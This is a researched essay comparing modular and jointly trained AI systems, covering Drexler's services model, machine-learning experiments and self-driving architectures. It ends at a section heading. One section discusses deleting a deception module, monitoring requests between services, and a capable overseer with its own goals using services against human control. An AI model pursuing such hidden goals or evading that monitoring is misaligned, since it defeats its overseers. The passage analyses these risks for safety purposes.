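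Drexler's fourth premise therefore needs revising. When many tasks share training data and computing power, building a broad system may be the least resource-intensive way to get any one ability. Drexler thought that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path, because abilities that don't help with translation use up resources.

Running costs still favour specialisation. A general model is larger than most single tasks require, so a developer may adapt it to one task and then compress it until it does only that task acceptably. Suppose the general model costs 1 cent per use, the compressed one costs 0.1 cents, and compressing it costs \$1 million. The compressed model would pay for itself after about 111 million uses. A popular translation service might reach that number quickly, but a tool for a small law firm never would.

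The result would be an economy with many specialised services built from a few general models. The services would be separate products, but most of their knowledge would come from the general models' training. This is less modular than Drexler's proposal, in which separate components learn separate bodies of knowledge.

### When products become good enough

Business theorists have a similar debate about cars, computers and phones. Stratechery's 2024 article *AI Integration and Modularization* describes innovation researcher Clayton Christensen's theory that integrated products beat modular ones while products aren't yet good enough for their customers. Standard interfaces restrict what engineers can change, so a company that designs all the parts to fit one another can get more performance out of the same technology. In the early mainframe industry, no company could sell only operating systems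 or memory, because each part's design depended on the others. Once integrated products exceed what customers need, he argued, modular products displace them.

The theory depends on several conditions:

1. Customers want more performance than existing products provide.
2. Fixed interfaces hold performance back.
3. Products eventually do more than customers need, and customers then care more about price or choice than about further improvement.
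4. By that time, suppliers can specify what each part must do and buyers can check it.

AI products meet the first condition to different degrees. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* suggests that a small, cheap model might translate acceptably, while an AI running a company could benefit from more general ability than any person has. On Christensen's theory, translation should become modular before management does.

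There is less evidence about interfaces. According to Stratechery, Google's Gemini 1.5 model, which could process 2 million tokens at once, almost certainly required Google's hardware and model teams to work together. This is plausible, but it is inferred from the product. The two-signal example suggests that an interface stops limiting performance once it carries everything the next part needs.

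Products may never become good enough that customers stop caring about quality. Christensen repeatedly predicted that Apple would lose its lead in smartphones to modular competitors, but it didn't. Stratechery attributes this to costs of modular design that buyers notice but accountants can't measure, such as a worse user experience. It doubts that these costs will protect integrated AI companies, because most of their products are internet services rather than devices. It expects developers to treat models as interchangeable commodities, much as they treat processors. However, it thinks integration would have the advantage if reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people, required every possible efficiency.

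An integrated company doesn't necessarily train its parts jointly, though. Google can design its chips and models to suit each other without passing any error between them during training, and a company that owns two neural networks can train them separately. Ownership makes joint training easier to arrange, but Christensen's theory is about who designs the parts and doesn't directly cover how they learn.

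### Teams, replacements and tests

Companies have a practical reason to keep parts separate even when joint training would perform slightly better. If the interfaces between parts stay fixed, ten teams can improve ten parts at once. In a jointly trained system, a change to one part can disrupt all the others, so the teams have to coordinate each release. Parallel work gives the modular company a speed advantage when its products improve quickly.

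Separate parts also reduce dependence on one supplier. Microsoft had built its AI products around OpenAI's models when OpenAI nearly collapsed in 2023. According to Stratechery, Microsoft then put more effort into a platform that let customers switch between models. A company can replace a part only if the rest of its system hasn't adapted too closely to it.

Modular systems can be far easier to test. If a system has three parts and each can face 100 kinds of input, testing every part alone takes 300 tests, while testing every combination takes $100^3$, or 1 million. The saving is real only if a part's behaviour doesn't depend on what the other parts are doing, so developers still need to test the whole system. Drexler adds that developers can reuse a well-tested component, such as a vision system, in products with different purposes. *Going Places* likewise finds modular robots easier to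 debug and reuse, but notes that integrated ones may gain from cooperation between their parts. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes a similar trade-off between transparency and flexibility in self-driving cars.

Legal responsibility could also favour either design. When a product made of separate parts fails, investigators can compare each part's output with its specification and may be able to identify the supplier at fault. If a buyer has retrained all the parts together, no supplier can still vouch for its own part. Buyers in medicine or aviation might therefore pay for modular designs. But a single company that accepts responsibility for everything could offer a simpler contract and train the system however it liked.

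### What depends on the answer for safety

If a network keeps dangerous traits in separate modules, developers might be able to remove them. For example, they could find the module responsible for deception, set its weights to zero, and train the rest of the network to recover any useful abilities it lost. Some researchers have suggested training a model to misbehave in limited ways, so that the misbehaviour forms a module that developers can delete.

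This works only if the dangerous trait has its own module, the module does little useful work, and further training doesn't recreate it. Han and colleagues found specialised neurons, but this is only mildly encouraging because most of the network was shared and they didn't study deception. Training for modularity doesn't yet solve the problem either. Rossigneux and Haroun made only a few layers modular and, as they acknowledge, didn't recover complete circuits, which are chains of modules that carry out a computation across many layers. If deception depended on such a chain, removing a module from one layer might leave other routes to the same behaviour.

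Integration also weakens the limits on the information each part has. Drexler points out that a component can't pass on information it doesn't have, however obscure its messages are. A developer could therefore limit a service by controlling its inputs. Monitoring requests between services might also reveal dangerous plans. A system that organises food production would normally request help with cooking and delivery, so a request for help making neurotoxins should cause alarm.

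Joint training makes both methods less reliable. When the final error passes back through a service, its weights come to reflect the goals and data of later parts, even if it never receives those data as input. This makes it harder for developers to say what the service doesn't know. A merged system may also make no separate request for knowledge about neurotoxins, because the same network already contains it. Reading the messages between parts helps only if they carry most of the important information.

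Separate services may share the same flaws and miss the same errors if most of them are adapted copies of one foundation model. This could weaken the checks Drexler expects, in which developers use competing services to review one another's work. A bank that uses two such services to approve a payment may be only slightly better protected than if it used one.

A system made of safe parts can still be dangerous. Engineers can understand every transistor in a computer without knowing what a neural network running on it has learned. Similarly, one program might find a company's suppliers, another might write emails in any style, and a third might fill in payment forms. Each is useful and fairly harmless, but a system told to raise money could combine them to commit fraud. If every part could predict the effects of the whole system and were designed to prevent harm, the parts might refuse such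 requests, but simple parts can't make that prediction.

Drexler accepts that combinations of stable services could behave in unexpected and harmful ways, but he thinks developers would find this easier to prevent than the misbehaviour of a single AI that can modify itself. Ngo is less optimistic because something must decide how to combine the services. An overseer that could do this for any task would need a broad understanding of the world and the ability to make long plans. If it had its own goals, it could use the services to pursue them. Developers could divide the overseer into limited services too, but it might then perform worse than a unified one.

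Competition could make the overseer more powerful over time. Ngo gives the example of a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice or on how another AI carries it out. The company would have little reason to keep the executive, and might combine the two AIs into a system with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed in discussions with Ngo that this would be dangerous. The company's services could remain separate, with well-defined jobs and readable messages, even if no people remained to read those messages.

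## Can parts trained separately match parts trained together?

Parts trained separately can match parts trained together, or come close, when both approaches use the same amount of computation. Separate training usually processes more data with that computation, but joint training can still perform better when both see the same data. After training the parts separately, some developers keep them separate permanently, and others merge them into one model. Developers can also train everything together and let a division of labour develop, but this can fail even when a simple and ideal division exists.

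### When the right division is known

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, built tasks whose correct division they knew in advance. In the simplest version, a network receives two random numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the index $c$ of a rule, and must output

$$y = \alpha_c x_1 + \beta_c x_2.$$

Each rule has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If these are 2 and 1 for the first rule and −1 and 3 for the second, the input (1, 2) should give 4 under the first rule and 5 under the second. Other versions of the task suited recurrent networks and attention. Mittal and colleagues used between 2 and 32 rules, gave each modular network one module per rule, and trained about 20,000 models in all.

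They compared four designs with roughly the same number of parameters. The designs differed in how the network chose a module, and Mittal and colleagues counted how often each did best:

| Design | How the network chooses a module | Share of experiments won |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal modular network | Each rule always uses its own module | 61.4% |
| Rule-guided modular network | Learns to choose, seeing only the rule | 20.5% |
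| Ordinary modular network | Learns to choose, seeing the rule and the numbers | 7.3% |
| Single network | Has no separate modules | 10.8% |

When compared directly, the ordinary modular network beat the single network 59.6% of the time. It does worse than the single network in the table, probably because the ideal network wins in the cases where modules help. With only a few rules, a single network often did as well as a modular one or better. These figures count wins, so they don't show how large the differences were, but the ideal network's advantage over the ordinary modular one grew with the number of rules.

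Mittal and colleagues prove that, given enough capacity, both the ordinary modular network and the single network can compute anything the ideal network can. But training didn't find the ideal solution, even with an unlimited supply of fresh examples. This is evidence against the second premise in the case for integration, that training will find the useful connections if it has enough resources.

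One cause was collapse, in which some modules do little or nothing. Mittal and colleagues show a network with four rules and four modules in which one module was never active and another handled two rules. They measured the worst case by

$$C = 1 - R\,\min_m p(m),$$

where $R$ is the number of modules and $p(m)$ is module $m$'s average share of the work. If four modules share the work equally, $C$ is 0. If the least-used module does 10% of it, $C$ is 0.6, and an idle module makes it 1. Collapse got worse as the number of rules rose, even in the network that chose modules by looking only at the rule. Mittal and colleagues suggest a load-balancing term as one possible remedy.

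The ideal network resembles a separately trained one because a module that is switched off receives no gradient, so each module learns only from examples of its own rule. All the modules still share the layers that encode the input and produce the output. The experiment suggests that developers who know the right division should impose it. But the rules were artificial, and Mittal and colleagues used general settings for all the networks instead of tuning each design. Text doesn't come with a list of rules, so developers of language models divide it by subject and hope that subjects are a good substitute.

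### Copying a model and joining the copies

Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-Train-MiX*, described a way to do this at Meta. They started from Llama-2 7B, a general language model with 7 billion parameters, and proceeded in four steps:

1. They made three copies of the model.
2. They trained one copy on 201 billion tokens of mathematics, one on 210 billion tokens of code and one on 42 billion tokens of Wikipedia. No errors or weights passed between the copies.
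3. They joined the three copies and the original into one mixture-of-experts model. In each layer, the four feed-forward networks became four experts, and a new router chose two of them for each token. For everything else, including attention, they averaged the four models' weights.
4. They trained the joined model on another 80 billion tokens from all the subjects.

The first two steps produced specialists that did well in their own fields but lost ability in others. The mathematics copy solved 39.5% of GSM8K word problems, up from 14.7%, but its score on a trivia test fell from 58.5% to 37.1%. The code copy's trivia score fell to 29.9%. The joined model recovered general knowledge and kept much of the specialists' skill.

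The fourth step is joint training, and it took 23% of the computation. To see whether the separate stage was worthwhile, Sukhbaatar and colleagues also made a mixture-of-experts model from four identical copies of Llama-2's feed-forward networks and trained it jointly throughout:

| | Separate training, then joint | Joint training throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed | 533 billion | 252 billion |
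| Computation | 926 GPU-days | 1,007 GPU-days |
| Mathematics | 27.4 | 28.2 |
| Code | 34.0 | 30.7 |
| Average over all subjects | 47.9 | 47.3 |

The separately trained model processed more than twice as much text with slightly less computation. A single copy uses about 6.7 billion parameters for each token, while the joined model uses 11.1 billion. The copies also don't need to exchange updates, a step that slows training on many machines. So the advantage of separate training here was speed, and there is little sign that isolating the subjects from one another helped.

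The 0.6-point difference in the averages is too small to show which method is better. Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained another joint model on the same 533 billion tokens as the separate one, and it scored 46.3. That is a point lower than the joint model in the table, which was trained on less than half as much text, in a different mixture. The choice of text evidently mattered at least as much as whether the parts were trained together.

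In shorter trials of 10 billion tokens, freezing the experts during the joint stage and training only the rest of the model made almost no difference to the average score. Sukhbaatar and colleagues infer that the experts had already learned their subjects and that the joint stage mainly adjusted the router and the averaged attention weights.

Without load balancing, the joined model relied heavily on the mathematics expert and hardly used the code expert, even though both were already specialists. With load balancing, the code expert became the most active in both subjects, and in the short trials the score on a coding test rose from 19.5% to 27.4% while the GSM8K score fell from 34.6% to 29.8%. Joint training can change what the model uses an expert for, even when a developer has decided what that expert learns in separate training.

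### Experts that never train together

Some organisations can't take part in a joint training stage because they can't share their data. For example, privacy law may forbid a hospital to share medical records that would improve a language model. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, designed a method for such cases. Each data owner trains an expert alone and shares only the expert's weights.

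Experts trained in complete isolation diverge and work badly together, so the method trains each one alongside the same frozen parts of a public model. Each data owner builds a small mixture of experts from that model, with two experts per layer. One is the public model's own feed-forward network, which stays frozen. The other starts as a copy of it and is trained on the owner's data. Attention is also frozen. A version without this arrangement averaged 38.8 over a set of tests, compared with 46.7 for the full method.

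The router needs a similar workaround, because a normal router learns by comparing all the experts. Each owner trains one row of router weights, which scores the owner's expert against the public one, and the developer later stacks the rows. Two private experts are never compared during training, so both may outscore the public expert on the same token. To make this less likely, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues subtract a little from each private expert's score. Suppose the public expert scores 1.0 on a token, a mathematics expert 1.4 and a news expert 1.2. Both private experts beat the public one, but after a deduction of 0.3 only the mathematics expert does.

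They then had the option of tuning the router, and nothing else, on 5 billion tokens of public text. Part of this text was chosen because it resembled the private data. For a model with one public expert and three others (mathematics, code and educational text), the averages were:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Separately trained experts, no tuning afterwards | 46.7 |
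| Separately trained experts, router tuned | 47.8 |
| Joint training with the same computation and half the data | 46.3 |
| Joint training with the same data and twice the computation | 51.5 |

Separate training scored slightly higher than joint training when both used equal computation, as in the Llama-2 experiment, but 3.7 points lower when both used the same data. Each subtask had only 100 questions, so the slight lead is uncertain. The 3.7-point gap suggests that experts learn something from training together that tuning a router can't supply. A company with more good data than it has the computation to process might therefore prefer separate training, while one that has already used its best data would get more out of that data through joint training.

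The parts keep their separate roles in the finished model. When Shi, Bhagia and colleagues built a larger version with seven private experts and removed the one trained on news, the model got worse at writing news articles, but its other scores barely changed. Because no other expert was trained on the news data, removing that expert also removes the data's influence. Removing experts from EMO doesn't guarantee this, because EMO trains groups of experts jointly.

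The experts still complement each other. On a group of nine multiple-choice tests, the public model scored 68.4 and all three private specialists scored lower, but the combined model scored 71.0.

### Choosing between whole models

The simplest way to keep specialists permanently separate is to leave each one as a complete model and send every question to one of them. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues also tested this, using a language model to read each question and pick a specialist. The average score was 40.8 with one language model and 40.0 with another, well below the combined model's 47.8.

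The system's score depended heavily on the router's mistakes. The mathematics specialist alone scored 50.4 on mathematics, while the system scored 41.5 with the router that did better in this subject and 21.5 with the other. A router inside a model can correct a poor choice at the next token or layer, but a router between whole models assigns the entire answer to one specialist, so a question about the physics of a news event can't draw on two. Averaging the predictions of several specialists did better, at 43.4, but required running all the selected models.

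Training parts separately hurts performance less when every question clearly belongs to one subject. *KALAVAI* (2026) describes three specialists in code, science and fiction, each trained for 2,000 steps from the same 410-million-parameter base model and then joined by a router. The joined system predicted text 0.47% better than one model trained for 6,000 steps on an even mixture of the same subjects. Always using the best specialist for each subject would have given almost exactly the same loss, so the router seems to have done little more than pick the right specialist. Matching the single model with equal training computation is also less impressive because the joined system keeps all three specialists and therefore has more parameters.

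### Adding skills to a finished model

Freezing everything except the feed-forward networks let experts trained on private data fit together, but the same method worked poorly for teaching behaviour. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further, first to imitate good answers and then with rewards for correct ones. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, found that experts given this further training performed much worse when the rest of the model stayed frozen. They suggest that new behaviour requires changes to attention, and that the model has to learn new markers, such as one that opens a passage of reasoning.

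Morrison and colleagues solved this by unfreezing the shared parts gradually. They kept these parts frozen while each expert trained on large amounts of text about its subject. They unfroze the layers that handle input and output tokens when the expert learned to imitate answers, and all the shared parts when it learned from rewards. This gave each expert a different version of the shared parts, so they averaged the versions when they joined the experts. Finally, they trained only the router, on 5% of the example answers.

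They added experts in mathematics, code, tool use and safety to a 7-billion-parameter model that already worked as a chatbot. They compared the result with models retrained on all four subjects together:

| Test area | Original model | Separate experts, joined | Joint retraining, all stages | Joint retraining, last stages only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 28.5 | 28.4 | 27.0 | 28.6 |
| Reasoning | 29.8 | 30.8 | 31.8 | 31.3 |
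| Chat | 48.9 | 38.7 | 43.2 | 43.9 |
| Mathematics | 23.6 | 56.2 | 55.9 | 48.7 |
| Code | 11.8 | 49.9 | 59.6 | 43.6 |
| Tool use | 25.3 | 45.6 | 45.9 | 45.3 |
| Safety | 51.3 | 94.0 | 90.4 | 92.8 |
| Average | 31.3 | 49.1 | 50.5 | 47.8 |

Full joint retraining scored 1.4 points higher than separate training, almost entirely because of code. The comparison favors separate training, since the joined model has five experts in each layer and the retrained models are ordinary ones without experts. Separate training did better on safety, however. Morrison and colleagues think this is because rewards for mathematics and code came late in joint training and made the model lose some of what it had learned about refusing harmful requests.

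They also say that adding or updating an expert does not degrade performance in existing domains. Mathematics and code scores held up as they added more experts, but the chat score fell from 48.9 to 38.7, further than under joint retraining. Most of that fall came with the first two experts. The original chatbot's feed-forward networks were still in the model, unchanged, but the shared parts around them had changed.

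The strongest commercial argument for this design is the cost of updates. A company that adds one subject at a time and retrains on everything each time pays for one subject, then two, then three, and so on. For $k$ subjects the total is

$$1 + 2 + \cdots + k = \frac{k(k+1)}{2},$$

or 10 units of training for four subjects and 55 for ten. With separate experts the totals are 4 and 10, plus a small amount for the router. A company that updates its model every month may accept a slightly lower score for that saving. The saving shrinks if it collects all its improvements and retrains once a year.

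### Why averaging the weights can fail

A mixture of experts keeps the separately trained networks side by side, so the joined model is larger than any of them. Developers who want a model of the original size can average all the weights instead, which removes the boundaries between the parts. Morrison and colleagues averaged the weights of their four specialists. The average score was 36.9 without the stage of training on large amounts of text about each subject, and 6.5 with it.

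The two-input network from the first section shows what can go wrong. One modular network uses $h_1$ for $x_1$ and $h_2$ for $x_2$, with $y_1 = 2h_1$ and $y_2 = 3h_2$. Another does the same job with its hidden units swapped, so that $h_1 = x_2$, $h_2 = x_1$, $y_1 = 2h_2$ and $y_2 = 3h_1$. Both are perfect. The average of their weights gives

$$h_1 = h_2 = \frac{x_1+x_2}{2}, \qquad y_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad y_2 = 1.5\,(x_1+x_2),$$

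which is wrong for both outputs. Copies of one model begin with their units in the same places, so averaging can work if they don't move far. The longer they train apart, the less likely it is that a given weight still has the same function in both.

Merging is especially difficult when the parts should behave in opposite ways. Some developers want one model that can either answer at once or write out its reasoning at length first, depending on a signal from the user. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) reports that averaging a specialist in short answers with a specialist in long reasoning produced a model that collapsed into one mode and ignored the signal. Specialists in different subjects also merged badly, because any merging ratio that favoured one subject hurt another.

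One likely reason for the collapse is that neither specialist needed to learn what the signal means. As a simplified example, suppose a model reasons at length when an internal score is positive. The long-reasoning specialist always produces +4 and the short-answer specialist always produces −4. If the merged model gives the first a weight of $r$, its score is $4r - 4(1-r) = 8r - 4$, whatever the user asked for. It reasons at length every time if $r$ is above one half and never if $r$ is below. If both models had learned to produce +4 or −4 depending on the signal, any average of the two would do the same.

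The remedy in *Mixture-Trained Merging*, training each branch on a mixture of the objectives instead of only one, fits this account. The merged model then kept short answers short and long ones long over a wide range of ratios, and branches for different subjects became easier to combine. Morrison and colleagues had also mixed general examples into every specialist's training. So the parts that merge best have had some of each other's training, which makes them less separate even before merging.

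### Specialists as teachers

Developers can also use the specialists to train a single model, a process called distillation, and then discard them. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes an early case, in which the Chinese company DeepSeek transferred reasoning skills from one of its R1 models, which write long chains of reasoning, into its standard model, V3. DeepSeek wanted V3 to check and reconsider its work as R1 did, but also wanted to keep control over the length and style of V3's answers. The report says V3's reasoning improved notably.

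Two years later, specialists had become a regular stage of training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a separate expert for each of several domains, including mathematics, coding, instruction following and agent tasks. These experts are whole models, separate from the small experts inside V4's layers. Each one first learns to imitate good examples from its domain. During reinforcement learning, it then writes a group of answers to each question, a reward model built for that domain scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. According to *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni were trained similarly.

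A final model then learns from all the experts. It writes its own answers, and at each token training compares its probabilities with those of a teacher. The loss is the reverse KL divergence,

$$D = \sum_{v} s(v)\,\ln\frac{s(v)}{t(v)},$$

where $s(v)$ and $t(v)$ are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token $v$. Suppose there are two possible tokens. If the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1 and the student gives each 0.5, $D$ is about 0.51. It falls to 0.04 if the student moves to 0.8 and 0.2. Since the student writes the text, it gets corrections for the mistakes it actually makes, including ones that a teacher would never make.

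This reverses the order used for FlexOlmo. The teachers are trained separately, with rewards suited to their own domains, but the same student is trained on lessons from every domain. The procedure doesn't reserve any part of the student for mathematics or code. If the finished model has a module for mathematics, it arose during training in the same way as in the models that Han and colleagues studied. DeepSeek's use of specialists is therefore evidence that separate training is useful, but it isn't evidence either way about whether the final model is modular.

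DeepSeek says the last stage is meant to combine the experts' distinct skills. That leaves open whether one round of reinforcement learning on all the rewards together would have worked as well. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) directly compares separate and joint training in the development of a language model for a company's internal use. The developers trained three specialists by reinforcement learning and merged their weights, and also trained one model on all three rewards at once. The jointly trained model had trouble balancing the domains, both at 8 billion parameters and at a larger size.

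The developers chose separate training for practical reasons. With joint training, they had to search for the right balance of rewards and would have to repeat those training runs whenever they added a skill. With merging, they could train one more specialist and then try different proportions, which requires only tests. This supports the claim that joint training is harder to tune, but it doesn't show that a well-tuned joint model would be worse. The training budgets were also unequal, with one run getting 1.7 times as much as the others.

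Merging also requires a search, because the developers combined the models two at a time and the result depended on the order. They tried all the combinations of their three specialists. Three models have only six possible orders, but ten have more than 3.6 million, so a company merging many models would need a shortcut. Distillation avoids this problem because the student can learn from any number of teachers in the same run, but it requires another round of training.

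### Images and text

Models that handle both images and text are a different test because their parts receive different kinds of input. In the common design, late fusion, a vision encoder turns an image into a set of vectors and passes them to a language model. Developers often train the two separately, connect them, and then continue training on images and text together. The alternative, early fusion, has no separate encoder, and one network processes pieces of the image and pieces of text from its first layer onward.

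Late fusion lets developers reuse two models that already work, and Shukor, Fini and colleagues acknowledge in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) that it needs remarkably little data. But as with the scanned invoice, the encoder may leave out a detail that matters later, unless the developer keeps training it in the joint stage.

Shukor and colleagues, most of them at Apple, trained 457 models and found that late fusion had no inherent advantage over early fusion. Early fusion did better in smaller models, needed less computation to train and was easier to deploy. But they studied native models, which learn from images and text from the start, so the result bears mainly on whether a model should have a separate encoder, and much less on whether that encoder should be trained separately. A company that already has a good encoder and a good language model may still save money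 by connecting them.

The early-fusion models are also the best example here of joint training producing a division of labour. When Shukor and colleagues added mixture-of-experts layers, the models performed significantly better and learned weights specific to images or to text, even though the designers hadn't assigned any expert to images. In Mittal and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, joint training failed to match modules to rules far simpler than vision or language.

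The kind of input probably explains much of the difference. A piece of an image and a piece of text have very different vectors, so a linear router can easily tell them apart from the first layer. They also need different processing, at least at first. In Mittal and colleagues' tasks, the numbers looked the same under every rule, and only the index showed which module should handle them. Text on different subjects falls between these cases, since a legal contract and a medical report share most of their grammar and many of their words.

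Specialised weights don't prove that a network has independent modules, though. Some of the improvement could have come from the extra parameters that experts add, and an expert that receives mostly image pieces might still be necessary for text. A test for double dissociation would show how far the two jobs had separated. If removing the image experts barely affected text, a developer could leave them out for customers who never use pictures.

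## What happened when driving and robotics developers had to choose?

Driving developers have mostly chosen joint training, but many have kept distinct parts. Tesla and Wayve describe their systems as single networks, while Waymo trains several named modules together and adds a separate check on the result. This partly fits the prediction that integrated systems would gradually replace modular ones. Safety records can't show which design is better, because the companies also differ in their sensors, data and operating areas. Robotics developers have run more direct tests by blocking the error signal between two parts of one system. Blocking it helped in some early experiments, but letting it through has mostly worked better in the larger comparisons since then.

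### One pedestrian in a driving pipeline

The older kind of self-driving system is a sequence of stages that engineers build separately. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the usual order. Perception turns sensor data into a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds. Planning chooses a path for the car, and control turns that path into steering, throttle and braking commands.

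Suppose a car is travelling at 12 metres per second. A pedestrian 36 metres ahead is 4 metres from the centre of the car's path and walking toward it at 1.5 metres per second. The car will reach her in 3 seconds, when she will be almost directly in front of it. But a parked van hides her legs, and the car's perception system estimates her speed at only 0.5 metres per second.

| Stage | Output with the correct speed | Output with the wrong speed |
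|---|---|---|
| Perception | Pedestrian, 4 m from the centre, 1.5 m/s | Pedestrian, 4 m from the centre, 0.5 m/s |
| Prediction | 0.5 m past the centre in 3 seconds | 2.5 m short of the centre in 3 seconds |
| Planning | Stop | Continue |
| Control | Brake | Hold speed |

Prediction, planning and control all work correctly, but the car is still on course to hit her because of the error in perception. The system repeats the sequence many times a second, so a better estimate can still prevent the collision. If the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it needs 12 metres to stop, which leaves the system 2 seconds to correct the error.

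An interface can also leave out something important. According to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, object detectors typically output only a box around each object and a label. If a pedestrian is looking at her phone, the car should slow down, but the boxes and labels don't show where she is looking. Improving the planner wouldn't help, because the information never reaches it.

Separate training can also give perception the wrong priorities. A simple perception loss penalises a 1 metre per second error in a pedestrian's speed equally whether the pedestrian is about to cross the road or is walking in a park behind a fence. Joint training passes the planner's error back to perception, and that error is largest for mistakes that change the car's path.

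### Keeping the parts but training them together

UniAD, a driving network from 2023, keeps the named stages but trains them for the final plan. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) explains that its perception and prediction modules are transformers that pass one another queries, which are learned vectors, instead of a fixed list of objects. A planner uses attention to draw information from these queries and predicts the car's future positions. Each module learns its own task, but the planning error also affects what it passes on. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, calls UniAD a turning point because it treated detection, tracking and mapping as support for planning rather than as independent goals. In the pedestrian example, the tracking module could learn to include her posture in its vector if that improved the plan.

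In *PARA-Drive*, Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues (2024) questioned whether all of UniAD's connections were necessary and systematically removed parts of it. According to the summary in *Software-Hardware Co-Optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the planner depends on some upstream modules more than others. PARA-Drive therefore has no direct links between its modules. Perception, prediction and planning train together and all use the same internal bird's-eye view of the scene. Since no module needs another's output, a developer can switch some off while the car is driving. Weng and colleagues report that their design runs nearly three times as fast.

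This suggests that a part can be useful in training without being necessary in the finished system. Learning to detect objects improves the shared representation of the scene, which the planner can use without the detector's output. Removing the detector after training would have little effect on planning, even though the planner might have been worse if it had been trained without the detector.

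But the evidence from UniAD and PARA-Drive comes from open-loop tests, which compare a system's plans with recorded human driving. The system's plans don't affect the recording, so a small steering error never carries the car out of its lane. Ji and colleagues add that about 75% of the scenes in nuScenes, a common set of recordings, involve driving straight ahead, and that even very simple networks can score well on it. A planner may seem not to need a module only because the test contains few situations where that module matters. *DriveTransformer* (2025) also criticises PARA-Drive's tests for this reason.

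Ji and colleagues connected the map, tracking and occupancy modules of systems such as UniAD directly to the planner. They then tested the systems in a closed-loop simulation, which responds to the system's actions. The systems kept roughly their original accuracy and responded more than six times as quickly. However, Ji and colleagues also stored the networks' numbers less precisely and optimised the software for its hardware, so it is unknown how much of the speedup came from the new connections.

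In *UniTeD* (2026), merging separate perception and planning parts into a unified network raised PDMS, a composite driving score, by 2.8 points. *UniTeD* attributes the gain to joint learning, which it says removes an information bottleneck and reduces the build-up of errors. But a unified network also changes what the parts can share, so the 2.8 points don't measure the effect of joint training alone.

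### What Tesla, Wayve and Waymo say they did

All three companies have a commercial interest in presenting their own design as the right one. Tesla's change was the most abrupt. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, released in 2024, used a single neural network for everything from camera images to steering and braking, and removed thousands of lines of hand-written code.

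Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, on the reasons for the change. Tesla had used explicit modules because they were "so much easier to debug", but "codifying human values was really difficult". For example, a driver stuck behind a cyclist has to weigh the delay against the risk of passing, and it's hard to write a rule for every such case. This is a good argument against hand-written rules, but Tesla replaced the rules and merged the parts at the same time, so the change doesn't show that learned parts have to train together.

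Wayve says it uses one transformer-based model for the whole driving task, and that such a model adapts more easily to new cities. Yet its diagram shows a "safety expert sub-system". Understanding AI suspects that Wayve and Tesla play down the modularity of their systems because investors like the idea of a radically simple design.

Waymo also tried a single model, a research prototype called EMMA that turned camera images directly into driving plans and other outputs. It reasoned poorly about space and needed a lot of computation. Other single-network designs wouldn't necessarily share these weaknesses, because EMMA was built on a general language-and-vision model that wasn't made for precise geometry.

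The system that Waymo described in December 2025 has three main parts. One quickly combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Another, based on Google's Gemini, reasons about unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle on the road. The third, the world decoder, uses the output of both to predict other road users' behaviour and plan the car's path. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, the parts exchange learned vectors, and errors pass back through the whole model during training. Waymo researcher Dragomir Anguelov told an interviewer, "You can still have modules and train things end-to-end."

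The model also produces outputs that people and other programs can read, such as objects and road elements. Engineers can compare the list of objects with the actual scene, and a simulator can use it to recreate the scene. But the world decoder also receives the learned vectors, so finding a pedestrian on the list confirms that perception detected her without confirming that the planner used information about her.

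This makes the check on the final plan more important. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate AI-based layer that tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. This layer is described in the post as independent, but according to the earlier account, the world decoder also produces signals for validating paths. If the checker relies on the same perception as the planner, both may miss the same pedestrian.

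Suppose the planner proposes a dangerous path once in a million decisions and the checker misses 1% of these paths. If the checker's misses are independent of the planner's mistakes, a dangerous path gets through once in 100 million decisions. If half of the dangerous paths result from a perception error that also makes the checker miss them, one gets through about once in 2 million decisions. A separate checker is therefore much more valuable if it has its own source of information.

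### Waymo's case against a single network

Waymo published its ten lessons in August 2026, partly to argue against relying on one end-to-end system. Waymo agrees with its rivals that the industry's early collections of small modules became impossible to maintain, and it recommends fewer, larger models. But it opposes using a network that turns raw pixels directly into steering commands, because people can't easily tell how such a network reaches its decisions.

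Srikanth Thirumalai, who wrote the post, went further in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, saying Waymo had found that pure end-to-end systems did not meet its safety bar at its scale of operation. Waymo has tried both designs on its own cars, so it is better placed than most to compare them, but Axios reports no figures from those trials. Axios also points out that the standards Waymo wants regulators to adopt would favour its own head start.

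Axios names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies going further toward end-to-end systems, but quotes no reply from them. Tesla and Wayve had already based their case on the "Bitter Lesson", the observation that the best results in AI often come from simple methods with more data and computing power. On this view, Waymo's extra structure helps now but will hold it back later. Waymo could answer that it can remove a module that stops being useful, and Understanding AI makes the same point about Waymo's sensor module. Without that module, Waymo's system would be much like its rivals', so the architectural difference looks smaller than the public argument suggests.

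### Why safety figures can't settle the argument

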